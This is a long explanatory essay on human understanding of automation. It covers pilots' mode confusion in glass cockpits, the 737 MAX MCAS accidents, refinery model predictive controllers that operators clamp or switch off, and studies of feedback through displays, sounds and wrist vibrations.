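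In one incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew did so but left the original cruising altitude in the computer. At the point where the display showed the descent should begin, the aircraft stayed level and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. By the time the pilots worked out why and started down, the aircraft was well above its planned path. The computer, still following its rules as it had throughout, descended at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the path. This set off an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft to its maximum speed.

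For the second study, one of the researchers watched ten crews during 15 simulator sessions as they trained for the 737-300. The pilots soon learned the standard procedures, but later in their training they still had trouble with unusual situations, even when they knew the relevant facts. A pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottles do during a normal takeoff but be unable to work out what this meant for an aborted one. Psychologists call this inert knowledge.

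### Twenty pilots in a simulator

The third study tested understanding directly. Twenty airline pilots each flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft, averaging about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits, and six were finishing their training. Sarter and Woods built the flight around the problems from their earlier studies and asked questions during quiet periods to find out what the pilots expected the system to do.

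Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up an approach. On seven other tasks, more than 14 of the 20 showed gaps in their knowledge or awareness. Some of the results were striking:

- **Aborting a takeoff.** Sixteen pilots described how they would abort a takeoff at 40 knots without mentioning that they would disconnect the autothrottles. Below 64 knots, the autothrottles push the levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back.
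- **Leaving the approach mode.** Once the aircraft had locked on to the signals that guide it to the runway, there were three ways to disengage the mode. Three pilots knew all of them and seven knew none. Six thought that pressing the approach button again would work, which it does not.
- **Predicting the display.** Only five pilots could name both of the main mode indications that should appear during takeoff.
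- **Noticing a failure.** When the signal for the descent path failed, its indicator disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to realise that something was wrong, although they were looking straight at the display.

The takeoff result helps distinguish knowledge from awareness. Sarter and Woods counted 13 pilots who did not understand how the autothrottles work during takeoff, and three who understood but failed to apply what they knew. The other four responded correctly, though one did not know the reason for the response. A clearer mode indicator might have prompted the three to use what they knew. It would probably have helped the 13 less, because they did not know what the mode implied.

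Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to activate a mode after entering a new target, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But five of the experienced pilots tried to start the final descent by engaging the approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft stayed level. A state diagram of their understanding would have an arrow from "engage approach" to "descend" but would omit the condition that a lower altitude must be selected first.

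Many pilots also seemed unaware of the gaps. After the simulator session, one said, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can get by for a long time with a few familiar modes, so they seldom encounter situations that would expose their misunderstandings. Sarter and Woods add that poor feedback makes it harder for pilots to learn from experience, because they can't see what the system did and compare it with what they expected. If so, a better display might improve pilots' knowledge over months of flying, even if it couldn't rescue them the first time they misunderstood the system.

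This is better evidence for the second premise of Lee and Seppelt's argument, that complex algorithms are harder to understand, than most experiments on the degree of automation provide. But the researchers chose tasks that they expected to be difficult, so the high failure rates don't apply to ordinary flights. For the aborted takeoff, the pilots only described what they would do. There was also no comparison group with a simpler flight computer or a better display. The study therefore shows gaps in understanding, but not how many of them better feedback would have closed.

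The pilots needed to know which mode was active, what its target was, what would make it change and how to get out of it. None of their mistakes came from ignorance of control theory. A manual can state each of these facts in a sentence, but there are a great many of them, they interact, and a pilot may need one in a hurry after years of not using it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, raise the question of what a display can do for people who don't know that a piece of automation exists. A flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was meant to make the aircraft handle like the previous 737 model. It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The crew of the first flight, Lion Air 610, did not know about MCAS.

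Barshi, Degani and colleagues analyse the accidents by comparing a model of the machine with the pilot's model of it. Several automatic systems could move the stabiliser, including the autopilot. If one of them malfunctioned and drove the nose down, the pilot could normally stop the movement by pulling back on the control column, which worked a switch under the cockpit floor. MCAS disabled this switch because it was designed to act while the pilot was pulling back. Pulling back therefore either stopped the stabiliser or didn't, depending on which system was moving it. The designers could predict which would happen, but to a pilot who couldn't tell which system was active, the aircraft seemed to behave unpredictably.

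On the Lion Air flight, a sensor on the captain's side misread the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. As the aircraft left the runway, the false reading set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall. Alerts then warned that instruments on the two sides of the cockpit showed different airspeeds and altitudes. When the crew raised the flaps, they unknowingly armed MCAS, which acted on the false reading without checking it and pushed the nose down.

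The captain countered 21 successive nose-down movements with a thumb switch that moved the stabiliser back, and he kept the aircraft flying. He never mentioned what he was doing, so the first officer may have been unaware of it. When the captain handed over the controls, the first officer used the switch too little, and the aircraft dived into the sea. The captain evidently had a response that worked, but he may have had little to pass on without an explanation for the nose-down movements.

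The formal analysis points to a missing piece of information. Barshi and colleagues suggest that designers could have made the gap visible by displaying the mode prominently, adding an alert or educating the crew better. But they argue that the confusion began before MCAS activated. The 737's design leaves the crew to work out which side's instruments have failed, and this crew had to do so while the stick shaker was warning that the aircraft might stall. The first officer didn't respond when the captain asked for the first steps of the checklist for unreliable airspeed, and later had trouble finding it. Barshi and colleagues see these as probable signs of stress, which reduces working memory and narrows attention. On this account, another alert might have added to the crew's overload.

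Other researchers put more weight on what the automation failed to communicate. Barshi's 2024 article borrows Sidney Dekker and David Woods's description of some automation as "strong, silent, and wrong". Barshi argues that designers can't eliminate every way for automation to be wrong, but they can at least stop it from being silent. The description fits MCAS, which could move the stabiliser repeatedly without any message to the crew. Jamieson and Skraaning, whose nuclear simulator studies found little sign of the lumberjack effect, have worked with Jeffrey Joe on a discussion of the accidents as real-world experience with automation transparency, the principle of making the automation's state, reasoning or projected results visible to the operator.

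A light labelled "MCAS active" would have meant nothing to the Lion Air crew. They would have needed to know what MCAS was, that it disabled the switch in the control column, and that the thumb switch still worked. A message that the nose was trimming down and that pulling back would not stop it might have given them some of this information in terms they already knew. Nobody can say whether they would have taken it in while the stick shaker was going.

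Knowing about MCAS was not enough either. According to Barshi and colleagues, the crew of the second aircraft, Ethiopian Airlines 302, supposedly knew about it and had recently reviewed the procedure for disabling it. Their paper focuses on the Lion Air flight, so it doesn't establish whether the second crew failed to recognise what was happening or recognised it but could not recover. The first possibility would be a strong argument for a better display. If the second is right, the remedy would more likely be to limit how far MCAS could move the stabiliser, or to stop it from acting on one faulty sensor.

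## A refinery controller that operators switch off

Like pilots, refinery operators work with automation and often can't see why it acts as it does, but they usually have more time to think and are free to switch it off. The automation is model predictive control (MPC), a technique that dates from about 1980. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues write in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* that MPC often improves a plant's performance beyond what a skilled, experienced operator can achieve, but that operators who don't understand its actions may turn it off even when it is working well. This is close to the tradeoff that Lee and Seppelt describe.

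*Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* (Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues, 2022) describes a large model predictive controller at the Burnaby Refinery in British Columbia. It controls a catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as gasoline by mixing it with hot powdered catalyst. The catalyst picks up carbon in the process, and a vessel called the regenerator burns the carbon off with air so that the unit can reuse the catalyst.

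The Burnaby controller has 44 manipulated and feedforward variables and 64 controlled variables. (A feedforward variable is a disturbance that the controller can measure but not change.) Each of these 108 variables has a measurement, a target, an upper limit and a lower limit, so there are more than 400 numbers that an operator might need to look at when something goes wrong.

### From plant test to first move

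Before turning an MPC on, engineers move the manipulated variables and record how the rest of the plant responds. From these tests they estimate the gain *k* for each pair of variables, which is how much a controlled variable (CV) eventually changes when a manipulated variable (MV) goes up by one unit. The gain matrix is the table of all these numbers. If the controller moves several variables, the eventual change in controlled variable *j* is

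ΔCV_j = *k*_1j × ΔMV_1 + *k*_2j × ΔMV_2 + …

Elnawawi and colleagues give a small sample matrix in which raising the first manipulated variable by one unit lowers the seventh controlled variable by 0.96. It also lowers the eighth by 0.67 and raises the second, fourth and fifth by 3.47, 4.66 and 4.44. An operator who used the first manipulated variable to correct the seventh controlled variable would disturb four others. The sample has 48 cells. The Burnaby matrix has 2,816, though many are zero.

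The gains say where the plant will end up but not how long it will take. For that, many engineers use a simple model with a gain, a delay *d* and a time constant *τ*. After a single step in the manipulated variable, the predicted change in the controlled variable at time *t* is zero until the delay has passed, and then

change = *k* × ΔMV × (1 − e^(−(*t* − *d*)/*τ*))

With a gain of 2, a delay of 5 minutes and a time constant of 10 minutes, a one-unit step has no effect for 5 minutes, produces a change of about 1.26 after 15 minutes and reaches almost its full effect of 2 after 45. The controller adds up curves like this for all its past moves and the disturbances it has measured to forecast where each controlled variable will go if it makes no further moves. It then shifts the forecast to match the latest measurements.

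Next, the controller needs targets. Industrial packages usually calculate these with a linear program, a method for finding the cheapest or most profitable solution within a set of limits. Engineers give each manipulated variable a cost *c* per unit, which is negative if raising the variable makes money. The program looks for the changes that minimise

total cost = *c*_1 × ΔMV_1 + *c*_2 × ΔMV_2 + …

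while keeping every variable between its low and high limits. Because the costs and gains are linear, there is always a best solution at a corner where several limits meet. Elnawawi and colleagues say that a person would find it very difficult to run a plant at five or ten limits simultaneously, so operators tend to leave a bigger safety margin. Much of the controller's financial advantage comes from using up that margin. If no solution satisfies all the limits, the program ignores the limits on the least important controlled variables, in an order set by the engineers, until it finds one.

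A second calculation works out how to reach the targets. It lays out a series of future moves and minimises

sum of *w* × (predicted CV − target)² + sum of *q* × (move)²

over all the variables and all the time steps in the forecast. A large *w* makes the controller hold a variable close to its target, and a large *q* makes it move more gently. Neither has an obvious right value. Forbes and colleagues show a controller with a single input responding to the same change of set point with values of *q* from 0.1 to 1,000. Even after ruling out the two most aggressive responses, an engineer would have to choose somewhere between 10 and 1,000.

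The controller then carries out only the first move in the plan, usually by sending new set points to the PID loops below it. At the next cycle, often a minute later, it takes new measurements and recalculates the plan. An operator who has just studied the plan may see the controller do something else because the plan has already changed.

### Why its moves look wrong

At the linear program's solution, the number of controlled variables at a limit equals the number of manipulated variables free to move. When a manipulated variable reaches its limit, the controller has to stop holding one of the controlled variables at its limit, and the best settings for all the other variables may change too.

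The direction of an effect can also depend on what else the controller is holding steady. In an invented example, raising A by one unit raises X by 2 and Y by 1, and raising B by one unit raises both X and Y by 1. If the controller raises A by one unit while holding X steady, it must lower B by 2, and Y falls by 1. An operator who correctly learned in manual control that raising A raises Y will see Y fall, even though the controller's move is also correct.

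Elnawawi and colleagues describe two incidents at Burnaby that show what this can look like. In January 2020, the target for the unit's feed rate suddenly dropped, although the controller normally pushes it to its upper limit. The cause was in a downstream column that removes ethane. For several hours, the controller had been increasing the steam to this column to keep the ethane content and a temperature within limits. The extra steam made the pressure difference across the column surge, and the controller responded by cutting the feed at the front of the unit. Plant engineers thought a lighter crude oil and a build-up of ethane were the most likely physical cause.

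In the other incident, in September 2019, the controller repeatedly lowered its target for the temperature at the top of the riser, where the oil and catalyst react, over about 14 hours. After an upset, the plant needed a higher pressure difference across the valve that lets regenerated catalyst into the riser. If this difference is too low, oil can flow backwards into the regenerator, with a risk of explosion. The controller could raise the difference in three ways. The first had reached its limit, and the costs in the linear program made lowering the riser temperature the next choice. On a chart of the temperature alone, the controller would have looked unstable when it was protecting the plant.

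Elnawawi and colleagues don't report whether the operators interfered on either occasion. But the reason for each move was in a different variable from the one that moved, and someone checking one by one might have had to look at most of the 108 variables to find it.

### A paper machine that seems to overshoot

Even an MPC with fewer than 108 variables can confuse people. Forbes and colleagues give the example of a paper machine that dries paper with steam. Its operators want to keep moisture at the right level at the size press, partway along the machine, and at the reel, at the end. The steam pressure in dryer section 4 usually controls moisture at the size press, and the pressure in section 5 usually controls moisture at the reel.

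A disturbance pushes both moistures off target, and section 5 reaches its maximum steam pressure. If each moisture has its own loop, the first loop brings the size press back to its target and the reel stays too wet. An MPC that controls both lets the size press go below its target, because the extra steam in section 4 also brings the reel closer to its own. Forbes and colleagues say that some operators understand this immediately, but many don't. To someone used to single loops, the controller seems to have overreacted.

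An invented version shows why the odd result is the better one. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be how far the moisture is above target at the size press and the reel, in percentage points, and let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the extra steam in sections 4 and 5:

*e*₁ = 2 − *u*₁ − 0.5 × *u*₂

*e*₂ = 2 − 0.5 × *u*₁ − *u*₂

Setting both *u*₁ and *u*₂ to about 1.33 would remove both errors, but *u*₂ can't go above 1. With *u*₂ at 1, the errors are 1.5 − *u*₁ and 1 − 0.5 × *u*₁, so no value of *u*₁ makes both zero. A single loop sets *u*₁ to make the first error zero, while the MPC sets it to minimise the sum of the squared errors.

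| Controller | Extra steam, section 4 | Error at size press | Error at reel | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single loop | 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| MPC | 1.6 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The operator sees the moisture at the size press fall below its target and stay there. The natural correction is to cut the steam in section 4, which would make the reel wetter. To see that the controller is right, the operator has to know that section 5 is already using all its available steam and that section 4 also affects the reel, and a screen could show both facts.

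The operator would also have to accept the controller's priorities. If the engineers had given the error at the reel four times the weight, the MPC would set *u*₁ to 1.75 and leave errors of −0.25 and 0.125. The operator would see a larger overshoot in the same situation, only because of a number an engineer typed in, perhaps years earlier.

### How one tight limit can reverse a move

Operators can also cause strange moves by clamping, which means narrowing the controller's permitted limits until it has little or no freedom to act. They often have a good reason. According to Elnawawi and colleagues, *The MPC elucidator* (Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues, 2002) pointed out that plants tighten limits because of faulty instruments or local operating conditions. Conditions may take days or weeks to return to normal, and by then people may have forgotten to restore the limits. The paper analysed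 the work of MPC operators to design a better display for them, and found that the existing displays relied on tables of numbers.

Elnawawi and colleagues illustrate the result with a linear program that has two manipulated variables. Tightening the limit on one controlled variable reverses the best direction for one of the moves. The same thing happens with these invented numbers, in which *u*₁ is the change in feed rate and *u*₂ the change in reactor temperature, both measured from the present settings. The program maximises the profit, *u*₁ + 3 × *u*₂, subject to three limits:

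- compressor load: *u*₁ + *u*₂ must not exceed 5;
- an impurity in the product: *u*₂ − *u*₁ must not exceed 3;
- pressure difference across a column: 2 × *u*₁ + *u*₂ must not exceed 10.

Suppose the column's pressure sensor needs repair, so an operator lowers the third limit from 10 to 0 to stop the pressure difference from rising further.

| | Normal limit on the column | Clamped limit |
|---|---|---|
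| Change in feed rate | +1 | −1 |
| Change in temperature | +4 | +2 |
| Added profit | 13 | 5 |
| Limits reached | compressor, impurity | impurity, column |

With the normal limits, the controller raises the feed. With the clamp, it cuts the feed, although more feed is still profitable. It does this because raising the temperature now requires cutting the feed to keep the pressure difference from rising. Each added unit of temperature is worth 3 and requires giving up half a unit of feed, worth 0.5, so the trade is profitable until the impurity reaches its limit.

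Once the technicians have repaired the sensor, the clamp has no purpose, but the controller still holds the feed down. An operator who has forgotten the clamp, or who came on shift after a colleague set it, may decide that the controller is wrong and clamp the feed at its original rate. With *u*₁ fixed at 0 and the column still clamped, the temperature can't rise either, so the best solution is to do nothing and the added profit is 0. Together, two clamps that each seemed reasonable to the person who set them have disabled the controller.

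Boder, a consultant who installs advanced controls, describes this happening on a much larger scale in *Switching off*. A refinery called him in to look at an optimiser that ran several controllers on a cracking unit. The operators had kept it switched off for some time. He found that they had gradually clamped most of the limits on flows, temperatures and pressures, and many of those on controlled variables, until the optimiser had almost nothing left to adjust. He says this is the most common problem he has seen with multivariable controllers, and that operators sometimes don't realise their own changes are why a controller doesn't work.

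Better information would probably help most with clamping. The model is sound, the controller acts correctly within its limits, and the remedy is usually to restore a limit that someone changed. The operator doesn't connect the unwelcome move with the tight limit. Elnawawi and colleagues cite a 2011 patent for software that would work out which limits to relax and tell the operator.

### Switching it off, or leaving everything to it

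Operators are usually allowed to turn an MPC off. Elnawawi and colleagues explain that process plants give operators a lot of autonomy, and that designers put the MPC in a layer above the PID loops so that operators can switch it off if it behaves erratically and still run the plant.

Forbes and colleagues describe two ways operators may respond when they lose confidence in an MPC. Some may turn it off each time they don't understand what it is doing, and possibly leave it off for the rest of the shift. Others may hand over all responsibility to it and blame it for every problem in the process. In Lee and Seppelt's terms, the first is disuse if the controller was right, and the second invites misuse. Forbes and colleagues write from experience at Honeywell, which sells MPC software, and at Saudi Aramco, which has more than 100 of these controllers. They don't say how often either response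 occurs. Other sources provide more evidence of operators switching controllers off than of operators leaving everything to them. This may be partly because a control system can log when someone switches a controller off, but not when someone stops checking it.

Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* similarly says that operators quickly adjust or shut off a controller that pushes towards limits they find illogical or don't understand. But it adds that controllers generally stay on as long as they make the plant run more smoothly and don't make the operators' work harder. This suggests that operators may tolerate a controller they don't understand if it gives them no trouble, much as drivers tolerate antilock brakes.

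*Plant + Control System + Human* (Krebsbach and Musliner, 2003) draws on visits to more than five refineries and over a week of formal observation. Krebsbach and Musliner found that advanced control was all or nothing. While it was on, the operator took no part in the functions it controlled. When something abnormal happened, operators typically turned it off and took charge of everything themselves. By then the controller had pushed the plant close to several limits, so conditions could deteriorate quickly. This matches Bainbridge's warning that operators take over when the plant most needs skilled handling. A specialist quoted in Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC* says that operators who use MPC quickly lose their feel for how far to move the manipulated variables when it is out of service.

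Even an operator who understood the controller perfectly might well turn it off in an emergency, since the same specialist says MPC was not designed for abnormal situations. Understanding would help more with deciding when to turn it off and with knowing which limits the plant was already close to.

Krebsbach and Musliner also describe a simple loop on a cracking unit that opens a valve to add hot catalyst when the riser gets too cold. This works as long as the air supply stays constant. If a blower fails and half the air is lost, the temperature drops, the loop adds more catalyst, and the riser gets even colder. The official procedure was for operators to "fool" the controller, as Krebsbach and Musliner put it, by giving the loop an abnormally low temperature set point so that it would stop adding catalyst.

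The loop handled that situation no better than an MPC would have, and arguably worse. But operators could predict its mistake from one rule and cancel it by changing one number. With an MPC, they might have had to guess how dozens of variables would move after such a change, which helps explain why they turned the whole controller off.

### How much operators use it

The *Oil & Gas Journal* article reports that these controllers were running an average of 86 percent of the time in a Shell survey and 77 percent in a study of ethylene plants by Solomon, a benchmarking company. These figures are about two decades old. Statoil, the Norwegian oil company, listed a goal of at least 99 percent in normal operation as a stage in its MPC projects.

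Averages like these can hide large differences between plants. The article also divides MPC applications into four groups:

| Share of applications | What happens |
|---|---|
| 25% | Fail within months of commissioning |
| 40% | Fail within about three years, with inadequate support and no monitoring |
| 25% | Keep delivering reduced benefits, with good support but no monitoring |
| 10% | Deliver increasing benefits, with adequate support and online monitoring |

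The article gives no source for this breakdown, and it argues for monitoring software, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. They are also hard to reconcile with the uptime figures, unless plants stop counting controllers they have abandoned or count controllers that are on but achieve little. The second possibility is quite likely, because a controller with most of its limits clamped still counts as running even though it can adjust very little. In the formula *V* = *u* × *g* − *q* × *L* from the earlier example, *u* was the share of time the controller runs as intended, so uptime is only an upper bound on *u*.

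The two measurements also don't record why the controllers were off. The missing 14 or 23 percent may include equipment failures, maintenance, and shutdowns in which operators were right to turn the controller off. Only an unknown part of it comes from operators who didn't understand what a properly working controller was doing.

### When the operators are right

The main rival explanation is that operators switch MPC off because it is wrong. The model may no longer match the plant, or the engineers may have left out an important limit. A display of how the controller calculates its moves can't fix either problem.

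Boder lists eleven reasons why operators turn these controllers off, and only one is that they don't understand how the controller works. Most of the others are faults in the controller or its upkeep, such as an inaccurate model, bad tuning, or a linear program that pushes towards the wrong limits. Some operators simply prefer to run the plant themselves. Misunderstanding could still be more common than its single entry suggests, because the list doesn't show how often each reason occurs. The reasons also overlap. When a controller moves variables in a combination that operators dislike, Boder says, it may be doing the right thing and the operators may need training, or it may lack practical knowledge that the operators have.

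According to the *Oil & Gas Journal* article, something as ordinary as deposits in a heat exchanger can degrade a model, and a large controller contains hundreds of models, so finding the bad one takes time. A change in the market can also cause trouble. If a plant that used to sell everything it could make starts running at lower rates to save money, the controller will push against different limits, perhaps ones that nobody tested during installation. Forbes and colleagues cite a survey in Japan in which 33 percent of MPC users named dealing with deteriorating performance as a major problem.

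On the paper machine, it can be hard to tell a bad model from a good but puzzling decision. Suppose a unit of extra steam in section 4 now lowers the moisture at the reel by only 0.1, but the model still uses 0.5. Section 5 is at its maximum, as before. The controller keeps correcting its forecasts with new measurements, but it chooses its moves using the wrong gain. It settles where *e*₁ + 0.5 × *e*₂ = 0, because according to the model, more steam would no longer reduce the sum of squares there.

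| Controller, with true gain of 0.1 | Extra steam, section 4 | Error at size press | Error at reel | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single loop | 1.5 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| MPC with the old model | 1.90 | −0.40 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The MPC now makes the paper much too dry at the size press, with almost no benefit at the reel. An operator who complained that it was overreacting would be right this time, and switching to the single loop would improve joint performance.

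A display of the controller's reasoning would be almost identical in the two cases. It would show section 5 at its maximum and the size press off target for the sake of the reel. This would help the operator see why the controller should stay on if the model is correct, but it might persuade the operator to leave a bad controller running if the model is wrong. A display that compared past predictions with what happened would be more useful here, since it could show that the reel hardly responds to section 4. The operator would then have good reason to switch the controller off, but an engineer would still have to correct the model.

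Control Global's *Quicker plant testing and modeling* (2007) reports a talk by Greg Kautzman, a process control engineer at Tesoro's refinery in Mandan, North Dakota. The refinery commissioned a model predictive controller on its crude oil unit in 2001, and it ran for about a year. Then changes in the distillation section made its models inaccurate, and the operators turned most of it off. To fix this, Tesoro tested the plant again with software that moved 21 manipulated variables automatically. The tests took four days and building the new models took one, compared with 21 days for the earlier tests alone.

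Mandan is a fairly clear case of operators rejecting a controller that had stopped working properly. But the report also lists a lack of operator support among the causes of the decline. Kautzman was also speaking at an event held by the software's supplier, which had an interest in presenting the problem as one of testing and monitoring.

The timing of switch-offs could help separate the two explanations. If operators switch the controller off because its models are bad, they should use it less as the plant changes and more after engineers update the models, even if the screens stay the same. If they switch it off because they don't understand it, switch-offs should cluster around correct but unusual moves and be more common on shifts that missed the training. Forbes and colleagues offer some support for the second pattern. They say that use of MPC at Saudi Aramco is clearly better at plants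 where operators attend basic training and communicate well with the engineers, though plants that invest in training may also maintain their models better.

An experiment could settle more, and *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control and Human Operators*, a 2020 conference abstract by Ranjan and Kaisare of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, describes suitable equipment. The testbed simulates a plant with two reactors and a separator, nine measurements and nine valves. The plant turns a raw material into a product that breaks down into an unwanted by-product if the temperature gets too high. An MPC sets the temperature targets, and simple loops carry them out. Researchers can introduce disturbances and failures, and the system records every keystroke and mouse movement. It can also work with eye trackers and sensors that measure brain activity.

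The abstract gives no experimental results, but a testbed like this would let researchers vary the accuracy of the model and the quality of the display separately. They could then test whether a better display improves people's judgement, so that they keep an accurate controller on and turn an inaccurate one off sooner, or only increases their trust, so that they keep both on.

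## Enhanced feedback: telling the operator what the automation is doing

Enhanced feedback might be a light, a message, a vibration or a mark on a chart. Donald Norman blamed inadequate feedback for the trouble people have with automation, and he drew his examples from aviation.

### Norman's silent autopilot

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, says the automation of his day had an intermediate level of intelligence. It could take over work that people used to do, but it couldn't handle every abnormality, and it couldn't keep people informed the way colleagues do. He thought designers should make it either less intelligent or more so.

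In 1985, the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. This would have turned the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it could do no more. By then the crew had too little time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the pilots recovered it.

Norman asks what would have happened if the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead of to the automation. The first officer would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the crew would have started looking for the reason. For the captain, both cases mean handing over the flying, but only the first officer would mention the growing corrections.

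Another of his cases suggests that a crew member may not need to say much. On a three-engine airliner at 35,000 feet, the second officer noticed that one fuel tank was emptying although he was feeding the engines from another. He didn't know why, but he mentioned it to the captain, who sent him to look at the wing. Meanwhile the captain saw that the control wheel had turned to the right. When the first officer disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll. Fuel was pouring out of the wing, and the autopilot had been correcting for the imbalance.

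The pilots could have seen this earlier, because the autopilot moved the same wheel they used. Norman later took part in an informal repeat of the incident in a NASA simulator. The second officer again failed to notice the wheel, although he had read the report of the original incident. Available feedback may therefore be useless if nothing draws attention to it.

Norman's comparison with human crew members is a little unfair to the autopilot, because crew members don't always communicate either. He describes a commuter aircraft that crashed in Massachusetts in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The captain hardly ever answered the first officer's callouts, so his silence on the final approach seemed normal. In an earlier United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to be incapacitated during an approach, and 25 percent of the aircraft hit the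 ground. Norman takes these cases to show that poor feedback can cause trouble without any automation. They also show that replacing an autopilot with a person doesn't guarantee good feedback, and the captain of Lion Air 610 likewise didn't mention the corrections he was making.

Norman's evidence is a few incidents and two thought experiments, which isn't enough to estimate how many accidents better feedback would prevent. The control algorithms in those incidents were also fairly simple. The crews had trouble because the autopilot hid a fault by compensating for it, as Bainbridge had warned, not because its logic was hard to follow.

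Norman plausibly suggests that designers leave feedback out because the automation works without it. A designer asked to build a device that keeps the wings level has finished once it does so. Adding a message for one known problem, such as excessive use of the control wheel, would be easy, but the next problem will involve a different system. Norman thought that recognising unusual situations in general would require automation that could reason about the whole aircraft. His solution to poorly understood automation therefore includes more automation, which could itself be wrong or hard to understand.

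### The *Royal Majesty*

The grounding of the *Royal Majesty* fits Norman's argument well, because the crew didn't know the ship had fallen back on dead reckoning. The electronic chart combined the navigation data into a single position, and Lee and Seppelt point out that the crew could not see the underlying data.

A human navigator who had lost the satellite signal would probably have said so and called the later positions estimates. Lee and Seppelt note that mariners who plot positions on paper charts check each other's work and share their doubts as they go. The electronic chart did the plotting, so mariners had fewer occasions for those conversations.

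A chart could show some of that doubt as a circle around the ship that grows as the position estimate gets worse. If an unmeasured current pushes the ship sideways at half a knot, dead reckoning misses 0.5 nautical miles of drift in an hour and 12 in a day. A 12-mile circle that included shallow water would have given the officers a reason to check their position another way.

The officers might still have missed the circle, since they missed other signs that the ship was off course. Lee and Seppelt attribute the accident partly to people's tendency to rely too much on automation that usually works. An officer who trusted the chart might have ignored the circle too, especially if it had appeared on earlier voyages without any harm. An alert when the signal was lost would have been harder to miss.

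### What to tell the operator, and through which sense

The circle conveys the quality of an estimate, and the alert conveys a change of mode. Feedback about a controller can have several kinds of content:

| Content | Example in a vehicle or aircraft | Example in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| State | Cruise control is following the van ahead | The controller is on, but 12 of its variables are clamped |
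| Change of mode | Cruise control has dropped to standby | The optimiser has stopped setting targets |
| Effort | The autopilot is holding the wheel further over than usual | A valve is open further than usual for this feed rate |
| Nearness to a limit | The autopilot has used most of its permitted correction | A dryer section is close to its maximum steam pressure |
| Intention | The aircraft will start its descent in two miles | The controller plans to cut the feed over the next hour |

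On the China Airlines flight, the crew would have benefited most from seeing how hard the autopilot was working and how close it was to its limit. In a hypothetical version of the flight, the autopilot can turn the wheel by at most 20 degrees. It is already using 8, and a failing engine adds another degree every two minutes. A display of the current angle and its trend could warn the crew 24 minutes before the autopilot reaches its limit. An alarm that sounds at 18 degrees would give them only four minutes.

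The automation's intention is harder to display because there must be a plan that the designer can show in a form the operator can read. Vakil (1996), in *Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display*, reviewed autopilots and pilots' incident reports and found a lack of feedback about how the automation controls climbs and descents. His prototype displayed the automation's current and anticipated modes. A refinery's predictive controller computes its plan as a list of future moves, but the next calculation may replace it.

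The designer also has to choose a channel for the feedback. Sarter, in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*, argues that cockpits rely too heavily on focal vision. Pilots have to look straight at an indicator to read it, so they can read only one at a time, and a small change elsewhere won't attract their attention. Peripheral vision is good at detecting movement and changes in brightness and takes little conscious effort, but people's useful field of view can shrink under stress.

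Sound reaches operators wherever they are looking, but they can't go back and check it later. Designers use touch least, although the stick shaker on an airliner is a familiar example. Automation can also remove feedback through touch. Lee and Seppelt warn that automatic lane keeping may take away the forces a driver normally feels on the steering wheel while leaving the view of the road unchanged.

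### Vibrations and lights in the cockpit

Nadine Sarter, who had studied pilots' understanding of the 737-300 with David Woods, went on to test these channels. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) describes an experiment she ran with Aaron Sklar. Twenty-one flight instructors, who averaged more than 600 hours of flying, flew a desktop simulator of a modern airliner and had to detect mode changes they had not commanded. A third had only the usual visual indications, a third had only a vibrating device on the wrist, and a third had both.

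The pilots with visual indications noticed 83 percent of the changes, while those in the two vibration groups noticed nearly all. For one kind of event, the vibration cut the response time from about five seconds to two. For most others it saved about a second. Sarter adds that the advantage was largest when pilots were busy managing the automation, and that the vibrations didn't make them worse at following the flight path or spotting traffic.

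Peripheral displays gave a smaller benefit. Nikolic and Sarter (2001), in *Peripheral visual feedback*, compared the standard mode indications with a more conspicuous version of them and with a strip of light along the bottom of both monitors. With either alternative, pilots detected more mode changes and responded faster, and their other visual tasks were disrupted no more than with the standard display. But they still missed a considerable number of changes. Sarter reports a later experiment in which peripheral signals were much easier to miss when objects of a similar colour moved in the background, as many do on a modern cockpit display.

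The signals also showed which of two kinds of mode change had occurred, using different colours on the peripheral displays and vibrations on the inside or outside of the wrist. Pilots misidentified only one of 576 changes with the peripheral displays and seven of 168 with the vibrations.

These are good results for such simple devices, although each group in the vibration study had only seven pilots. Detecting mode changes was also an explicit task in both experiments. In the earlier 737 simulator study, some pilots took minutes to notice that an indicator had disappeared, when nobody had asked them to watch for it. Pilots might therefore do worse than 83 percent on an ordinary flight, so vibrations could help more there. But pilots who rarely felt a vibration might not remember what it meant.

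Unlike a buzz on the wrist, a visual signal can also show pilots where to look for the effect of a mode change. *Augmented visualization cues on primary flight display* (2019) recommends putting a green border around the affected flight parameter, such as airspeed, and claims that this lowers pilots' perceived workload and improves their situation awareness.

### Feeling the automation's command

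A person who steers by hand feels every correction. In *Embodied Supervision*, Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024) asked whether a supervisor would also benefit from feeling the automation's corrections.

They began with a simple controller that tries to keep a cursor at position *y* on a moving target at position *r*. Its command, *u*, is proportional to the gap:

*u* = *K* × (*r* − *y*)

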